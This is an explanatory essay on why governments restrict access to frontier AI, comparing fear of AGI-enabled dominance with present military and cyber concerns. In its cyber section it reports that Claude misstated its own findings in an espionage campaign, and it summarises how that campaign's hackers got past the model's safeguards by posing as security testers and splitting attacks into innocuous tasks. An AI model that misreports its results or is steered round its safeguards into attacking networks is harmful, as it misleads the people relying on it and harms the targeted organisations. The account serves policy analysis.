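# Why states restrict access to frontier AI: fear of AGI-enabled dominance or present security concerns

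## What governments restrict, and what it means to ask why

Since 2022, governments have begun to limit who may obtain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, or the means to build them. The United States started in October 2022 by restricting exports of chips to China. China proposed limits on exports of its own AI technology in October 2026. Both rely mainly on export controls, which require a government licence to transfer goods, software or technology to another country or a foreign person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

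A licence requirement can still allow exports. Much depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an exporter should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, said of the Chinese proposal in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that in most cases control does not amount to prohibition.

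Governments restricted chips first because chips supply the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train a model. Developers start with an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, then run text, images and other data through the model and adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers often measure the compute this uses in total arithmetic operations. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern described by scaling laws. If these laws hold, a country short of compute will struggle to keep up, however good its engineers, but they may not hold for ever. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews, reports that opponents of broad controls think the present way of building AI could give way to another, as earlier ones did.

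### What a state can restrict

Chips and the machines that make them are physical goods, so customs officers can stop shipments of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarizes the October 2022 rule, which covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items. A year later, BIS added less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's legal analysis *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries in all because Chinese buyers could get around the first rule through intermediaries.

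A company in Shanghai, however, can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there over the internet without owning any chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms. In November 2026 BIS moved to restrict this practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*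 puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the control if the data centre takes on such customers later, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Weights, by contrast, are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its maker. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep them secret. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The bureau never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's draft would instead restrict exports of weights and source code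 for models above certain size or performance thresholds.

People who use a chatbot, or companies whose software calls a model through an API (a channel by which one program uses another), receive the model's answers but not its weights. For years BIS did not count this kind of use as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the cloud industry has relied. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view when it required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them. China's draft, proposed within four months of that decision, would restrict the transfer of models but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, according to dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export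 Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026).

Finally, governments restrict people and what they know. American rules limit the work that "US persons" may do for Chinese chipmaking, and Winter-Levy counts visa rules among the tools that shape the flow of AI technology. American law can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the June 2026 order reached Anthropic's own foreign employees there. In China, a firm must now register before it sells or licenses the listed technologies abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

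Companies restrict access as well. A developer decides whether to publish its model's weights, who may use the model and which outsiders may see its methods, and a cloud provider or chipmaker can turn a customer away. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice from 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave cyber defenders access to the company's Mythos model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. But a company can bind only itself, it can reverse its decision at any time, and a competitor can sell what it withholds. A government can bind every seller under its jurisdiction and can stop a firm that wants to sell, as happened to Anthropic, which had put its Fable 5 model on general release three days before the order. Why firms hold back their own products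 is a separate question, and their reasons, such as liability, cost and publicity, reveal little about what governments fear.

Some limits on access fall between a government order and a company's own decision. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June 2026 another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. No order compelled it. The government's reasons for asking are still relevant to why states restrict access, even if the company agreed for reasons of its own.

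### The decisions in order

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- 17 October 2023: BIS widens the controls to more chips, more equipment and more countries.
- 13 January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with a control on model weights. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records.
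- Summer 2025: Washington lets Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a reduced-performance AI chip that it had blocked in April.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from foreign nationals. It relaxes the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June and later lifts the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.
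- 16 October 2026: China publishes a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports.
- 16 November 2026: BIS issues the rule on remote computing power, in force three days later, and formally rescinds most of the January 2025 system.

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, albeit "in fits and starts". An explanation of why Washington restricts access has to account for the eighteen months or so in which it was also loosening controls.

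### AGI, and a confusing change of vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and people who agree on one may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

American officials in 2026 often use "superintelligence" to mean ordinary AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" for what earlier documents called AI chips. According to The National, a Treasury official told Reuters that Washington wanted its partners in the International Monetary Fund to adopt the new name for AI in general. An official who speaks of protecting American superintelligence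 may therefore mean only Nvidia's current products.

Commentators can mislead in the opposite direction. ChinaTalk's discussion of the January 2025 rule was subtitled "Can Biden Secure the AGI?", but the rule's own summary cited national security and foreign policy interests. The subtitle is evidence of how some specialists understood the rule, but much weaker evidence of what the people who wrote it thought.

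### Motive, justification and effect

Asking why a government restricted something means asking about its motive, the consideration that led to the decision. A justification is the reason officials give in public or in law. The effect is what happens as a result, intended or not. People arguing over AI controls often confuse the three.

The effect of the June 2026 order went well beyond its instructions. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls this the "net effect" of the order. Anyone who inferred the motive from the effect would conclude that Washington also meant to deprive American businesses of the models, although the order covered only foreign nationals.

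Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order, a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on the risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence services. Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the concern. Officials have to justify a decision under the powers the law gives them, so they would probably have cited much the same provisions whether they feared hackers that summer or a Chinese AGI in 2030.

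The motive for the November rule is disputed. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese firms from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the rule was driven by the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Shanghai academic Chen Hong blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Neither man was present when the decision was made, and each has a side in the dispute. BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule gives Chen's claim a little support. Doshi's claim may well explain why the rule appeared that week, but it explains less about the content,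 because the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same loophole in January and lawyers called the rule "long-awaited". A rule's timing and content can have different motives, and a single decision can have several motives, each of which would have been enough alone.

### Where the two main explanations part

The dominance explanation is that governments restrict access because they fear a rival's future AGI would give it what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it hold lasting power over everyone else. The present-security explanation is that they are responding to military, cyber, intelligence and weapons uses of AI that exist now or are close. A third group of explanations competes with both and concerns trade, bargaining and domestic politics.

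The dominance and present-security explanations differ on when the harm comes. People who advise on export policy already disagree about timing. Winter-Levy found that supporters of strict control often expect abrupt breakthroughs soon, in which case even briefly holding back a rival may be very valuable. Many of their opponents expect AI to spread over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. A state worried about present security could restrict access without accepting either forecast.

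The two explanations also differ on what the harm is. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats this as the first public case of a largely autonomous cyber attack outside a laboratory. The victims of such an attack can repair their systems and prepare for the next one. In the dominance explanation, the harm would fall on every country except the leader and its allies, and those countries might never be able to recover.

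The explanations also differ in whether the harm depends on a technology that nobody has built. The espionage campaign used a commercial product, while lasting dominance through AGI would require someone to build AGI and its owner to turn it into power before others caught up.

### Being ahead

Many official statements fit either explanation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect "America's lead in the AI race". He might value that lead because the winner of the race gets AGI, because better models make better weapons this year, or because better models sell. Winter-Levy describes a long line of national security hawks for whom keeping a lead in militarily useful technology is reason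 enough, a view they held before anyone in government discussed AGI.

Many of these statements can be sorted by asking whether the reason given would still hold if AI stopped improving today. The concern reported behind the June 2026 order would still hold, because both models already existed. According to Mayer Brown, someone had warned officials of a way round the models' safeguards that exposed their ability to find and exploit software flaws. The risk China's commerce ministry cited for its draft, that non-state groups could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure, would also hold. The argument that any delay to a rival is worthwhile because a breakthrough is imminent would not. The first of Moolenaar's two reasons would hold, since ill-intentioned people could do harm with today's chips. His second is about leading the race, but if progress stopped there would be no race left to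 lead, only a fixed gap of some military and commercial value. That reason can't be classified until he says what the lead is for.

The question sorts reasons, but an official may have motives he does not state. A reason can also pass without concerning security. A government that wanted to protect its exporters, for example, would want to do so whether or not AI advanced further. Reasons about the near future are harder to classify. If an official restricts a model because next year's version could help an amateur make a pathogen, that reason strictly fails, because the version does not exist yet. But it belongs with present security, because the harm is a specific attack that does not require AGI.

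## The case that states fear a rival's AGI

The dominance explanation assumes that governments take a chain of predictions seriously. Developers keep adding computing power and their models keep improving, until one developer builds AGI. AGI then speeds up research, including AI research, so a short lead over rivals grows into a large one. The leader uses that lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It cannot credibly promise to leave other countries alone, so they have to slow it down beforehand.

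*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements of this view from AI executives and researchers and calls it the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters often speak of superintelligence rather than AGI, and some expected it as early as 2026 to 2029. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of decisive strategic advantage: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The claim that AI would provide such an advantage is much stronger than the claim that it will help armies or make its owners rich.

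### How a short lead could become a large one

Supporters of the doctrine expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI. A country's progress would then depend mainly on how good its AI already was, so the country with the best AI would improve fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* reportedly had readers in Washington, thought a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive.

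A simple model shows when a laboratory's relative lead grows. Let A be a laboratory's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate dA/dt = k × A^m, where k reflects the laboratory's computing power and m measures how strongly capability feeds back into research. If two laboratories have the same k, a follower that starts a year behind stays a year behind, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends on m. The ratio shrinks towards 1 if m is below 1, stays fixed if m equals 1, and keeps growing only if m is above 1.

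Amadori and colleagues report the belief that any gap could only widen once AI does the research. If rivals have equal computing power, that amounts to assuming that m is above 1, and nobody knows whether it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to evidence that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, but they accept that better algorithms might escape this limit, unless the gains from algorithms diminish too. Chip controls act on k. A rival with less computing power falls further behind in time as well, whatever m is.

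The leader would still have to turn better AI into power. Supporters mention new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that could undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge drone swarms, and automated factories that could mass-produce all of these. A country with such means could force every other AI programme to stop and so make its position permanent. All this assumes that the leader can control its AI. Other experts agree about the pace of progress but expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, which would leave no country dominant.

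### Why a promise would not be enough

Political scientists developed the preventive part of the argument to explain war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons they may fight anyway. Each side may have private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

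In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analysed the commitment problem for a state that is weak now but rising. To avoid a fight, it has to promise the stronger state at least what that state could secure by using its power today. Once the rising state is strong, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will if power shifts far and fast enough. The stronger state foresees this and acts while it is still stronger.

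Suppose two states divide $100 billion a year for two years. The established power could act now and secure $60 billion each year at a one-off cost of $10 billion, which leaves it with $110 billion. If it waits, the rising state will be strong enough in the second year to leave it only $5 billion. Even if the rising state hands over the entire $100 billion in the first year, the established power ends up with $105 billion, so it acts. Both would do better to split the money 60 to 40 each year and avoid the cost of conflict, but nobody can make the rising state pay in the second year.

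*War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Chips fit this description well. An American company earns money from each chip it sells to China, but if the dominance argument is right, the sale also strengthens China's position in every later negotiation.

Chip controls are far less drastic than war, though. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), defines preventive attack as the use of armed force or related means such as cyberattacks, as distinct from the tools of normal peaceful competition. A licence requirement takes far fewer resources than an attack and carries less risk, so a government might impose one out of a fear that would never justify a strike.

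The leading state also faces the commitment problem. Aschenbrenner proposed that once America was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal that included a promise not to interfere in its affairs. By Powell's reasoning, Beijing would have little reason to believe that promise, because America would be strongest when it had to keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

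### When restriction is worth its cost

A state that follows this reasoning weighs a cost today against a loss that may never come. It restricts if

p × r × L × d > C

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain the decisive lead, r is the share of that chance that the restriction removes, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, d is a discount because the loss lies in the future, and C is the cost of the restriction today.

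If, for illustration, p is 5%, r is 20%, L is $50 trillion and d is 0.8, the expected benefit is $400 billion. If only p changes, to 0.5%, the benefit falls to $40 billion. A restriction that costs $100 billion is therefore worthwhile only in the first case. It breaks even at p = 1.25%, and no official can reliably tell a 1% chance of such an event from a 2% chance. Two governments that agree on every known fact about AI could therefore still choose opposite policies.

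L is also a problem, because a government that can assume any loss it likes can justify almost any restriction, however small p is. Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that if people can credit AGI with every power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

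Timing affects r. Suppose chip controls hold a rival back for three years, until its own factories catch up. They may remove a large share of the danger if the decisive period falls within those three years. If AGI is fifteen years away, the rival will have its own chips by then, and the controls will have removed almost none of the danger. The distant loss also counts for less because d is smaller. Temporary denial is therefore worth most to those who think AGI is near.

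But AGI can also be too near for the controls to make a difference. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says some supporters now admit the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. He expects the world to be close to AGI well before then, and the Chinese chip industry to have made huge progress in the meantime.

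A restriction can also make things worse, in which case r is negative. If p is 5% and r is −5%, the restriction adds $100 billion of expected loss to the $100 billion it costs. This could happen if a rival cut off from foreign chips builds a better industry of its own. Triolo says that even the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt now basically admits that the controls sped up China's progress. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, disagrees. It notes that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures suggest that China has not yet made up for the lost chips in quantity, but they do not show how much slower its chipmakers would have moved without the controls.

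The rival could also respond politically. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state which races may convince its opponent that it has to race too. The opponent might even turn to force. In Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states keep the peace because they grow stronger by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. A state that expects others to halt its rise has less reason to wait. Triolo fears that believing American companies were close to AGI might lead Beijing to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces the most advanced processors.

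### The people who urge restriction

In an essay of late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", partly by "blocking or delaying" adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He later suggested that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei had warned that an American race with China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters.

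Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match their 2028 abilities until 2029 or 2030. According to Anthropic, computing power would produce this lead because a laboratory with more of it can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help build their successors. In the other, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

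Anthropic wants Washington to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and loopholes in the equipment rules. It also wants measures against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Finally, it wants help exporting American AI. As an American developer that competes with Chinese ones, Anthropic would gain commercially from all of these policies.

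The paper makes the dominance argument only in part. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. In its bad scenario, Chinese military hackers get into more critical systems, cheap Chinese models spread through poorer countries, and the balance of power moves in Beijing's favour, but China does not rule the world. Anthropic also cites existing dangers, such as the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Many of these reasons would remain if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The part that belongs to the dominance explanation is the idea that a lead compounds until it becomes durable, which depends on AI continuing to improve.

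Aschenbrenner comes closer to arguing purely from fear of a rival's AGI. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and that the side with superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power, including its nuclear deterrent, without significant casualties of its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, used similar language in its 2024 report, which recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But that advice was about building AGI, and the commission does not issue export controls.

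### Triolo's account of how the idea reached Washington

All these people say what governments should do, but that doesn't show that Washington restricted chips because officials accepted the argument. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, partly supports that explanation. It holds that the export controls are primarily about advanced AI systems that need enormous computing power, and only secondarily about semiconductors. That is compatible with fear of AGI, but a government worried about better targeting software could want the same controls.

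In the Cairo Review article, Triolo traces the controls to two sources. One was "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. The other was a fashion among American policymakers for "choke point technologies", which a rival needs and cannot easily make for itself.

Triolo says compute governance began among people worried about AI safety. He thinks Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, indirectly contributed some of the ideas through early papers on openness in AI development. In 2018 the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, drew attention to computing power as a key factor. These researchers were concerned about misuse by anyone. According to Triolo, the focus moved in 2021 and 2022 to China, as an authoritarian state that could misuse AI and might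 gain unspecified advantages if it reached AGI first.

He then describes how the idea entered government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was an early promoter of the view that choke points could slow Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders, was close to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing existential risks. Former CSET staff took posts in the White House and the Commerce Department. Triolo says they drove the work on export controls and strongly influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In autumn 2022 Sullivan gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security, and the first controls followed that October. Triolo sees the later rules as further steps in the same programme, up to the worldwide licensing system of January 2025 and the block on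 Nvidia's H20 chip that April. By 2025, he says, the belief that the first country to AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage guided officials.

Triolo also thinks the official reasons do not fit the controls. Officials cited China's fusion of military and civilian industry, and supercomputers that could model weapons. But he says the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. If the stated danger was small, officials must have acted on some other fear.

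Triolo's account plausibly traces the history of an idea, but it doesn't fully explain the decision to restrict chips. He relies on careers, funding and the writings of people around the government, and he attributes the belief in a decisive advantage to officials without quoting any of them. His evidence about Bostrom is also weak. According to the passage he cites, a small group is more likely to gain a large advantage through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power, which is hardly a reason to restrict chips. If Anthropic is right that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models, the official reasons explain the restrictions better than he allows. Choke points are also useful against a rival whatever one fears from it, so an official who learned about them at CSET could have used them out of concern about missiles rather than AGI.

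### Whether AGI would give a decisive advantage

Fearon, whose theory of commitment supports the preventive argument, doubts that AGI would cause the shift in power that the argument depends on. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country with AGI and a far larger economy would face the same obstacle to invading a nuclear-armed state.

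AGI could remove nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed every nuclear weapon an enemy could fire back, or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if missile defence became perfect, a frightened state could still smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

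This argument lowers L, but not to zero. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent values less than survival, and that China might use better targeting in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that AGI could greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a time if it disabled the enemy's command systems while protecting its owner's. He is arguing against arms races and pre-emptive strikes, so a government could agree with him entirely and still think chip controls are justified.

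Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate a rival. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which gives power over a rival only one step behind. Domination might require a system at level 30 when the competitor is at level 15. Spies could also steal the leader's weights, because AI companies are generally thought to be at security level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most capable states. Theft would give the thief an equally good model, but without enough chips it could run fewer copies. A state about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and a leader in a hurry might lose control of its own AI.

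They express the choice as a game between two states. The numbers show only the order in which a state prefers the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

Under the original payoffs, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet even under the revised payoffs, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their conclusion therefore depends on their further claim that a state can influence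 its rival through restraint, deterrence or verified agreements.

They support that claim by observing that no race to AGI was under way in mid-2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Part of this evidence has since weakened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves.

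Export controls also fit this game only partly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that both avoids slowing its own AI and tries to slow its competitors'. A government that restricted chips while strictly regulating its own developers would face less risk from haste, but it would still give its rival a reason to race.

### What advocacy reveals about motive

Even if the critics are right about AGI, officials may have believed otherwise, and a mistaken fear can still influence policy. Mueller argues that leaders' decisions depend more on what they believe about AGI than on when it will arrive or what it will actually do. But the writings of Amodei and Aschenbrenner are poor evidence of what officials thought.

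Aschenbrenner published in 2024, and Amodei's essay on a coalition of democracies appeared late that year, so neither could have influenced the controls of October 2022. The 2018 report and CSET's early work came before the controls, but they show only that the idea was available to people near the government.

Advocates also tend to write before a government has done what they want. Anthropic asked Washington to restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres six months before BIS did so, but the House had already passed its bill on the subject by then. An official could also have accepted the request because of present hacking, which Anthropic had taken care to mention. Later accounts by people who worked on the 2022 controls, such as Sullivan, Ben Buchanan and Chris McGuire, are better evidence of what those officials feared, although they too had reasons to present their decisions favourably.

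## The case that states are answering dangers that already exist

A government could have good reasons to restrict AI chips and models even if nobody ever built AGI. Armed forces and intelligence services already use both, and a rival that cannot buy them has to make its own or go without. According to the present-security explanation, reasons like these are enough to account for the restrictions.

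Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the logic of restricting chip exports to China "common sense" in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He argued that advanced chips are an input to military and intelligence power, that China is a serious competitor, and that a country should not give a competitor something to use against it or its allies. He compared the chips to jet engines and hypersonic missiles, which China had to develop without American help. He also said that he wants the United States to win the race to AGI and that denying China computing power helps, so present security is not his only reason. But anyone who accepts the comparison with jet engines can support the controls without having an opinion about AGI.

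### What armed forces get from chips and models

Weapons designers use computers to simulate what they cannot easily test. China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, so its designers depend on computer models of explosions. Missile engineers simulate how air flows around a vehicle at more than five times the speed of sound. BIS cited weapons design among its reasons for the October 2022 rule. AI chips run such simulations more slowly than their advertised speeds, because the simulations usually need 64-bit precision, while developers can train AI models at 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, one of the chips the rule covered, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits but only 19.5 trillion at 64, although a few thousand A100s still make a powerful supercomputer.

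Codebreakers use computing power to guess passwords and search for keys. Modern ciphers have too many possible keys to try them all, however many chips are used, so extra chips help mainly against weak passwords and badly built systems.

AI models can also do work that used to need a large staff. Intelligence services collect more messages, images and stolen files than their analysts can review, and language models can translate, summarise and sort them. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has used machine vision to pick out objects in drone footage. In early 2024 an official at US Central Command said the military had used such software to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

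But most of these uses need few chips. An army can sort satellite images with a modest model, running on hardware it already owns or gets from smugglers or domestic factories. Even Huawei's small output is probably ample for an army that gets its chips first. These uses explain why Washington would refuse to supply a Chinese weapons laboratory, but they are a weaker reason to restrict sales to the whole country. To justify the broader restriction, officials would have to believe either that the most capable models are dangerous in themselves or that nobody can keep civilian chips in China away from the army.

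### What current models can do to a computer network

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of a real attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

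Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, while a human needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. But Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on open-source tools that any security tester can download. All these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only activity on its own service and used the report to argue that defenders need models like Claude.

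The campaign is better evidence for some restrictions than for others. Limits on chip exports would not have stopped the hackers, because they used an American product over the internet. Limits on who may use the model might have stopped them, but only if Anthropic could detect their false identities.

These abilities have grown quickly in tests since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 from a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier,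 and a full attempt cost about £65, but no public model reached the end.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The institute also estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both newer models then exceeded that trend. The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

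A Chinese model can now do some of this too. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. But it never managed the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

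Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so those companies' ordinary customers get less help with attacks than the comparison implies. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days of the assessment, and no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The results still gave Washington a reason to withhold the best American models, since a hacker limited to Kimi K3 would have had a noticeably weaker tool.

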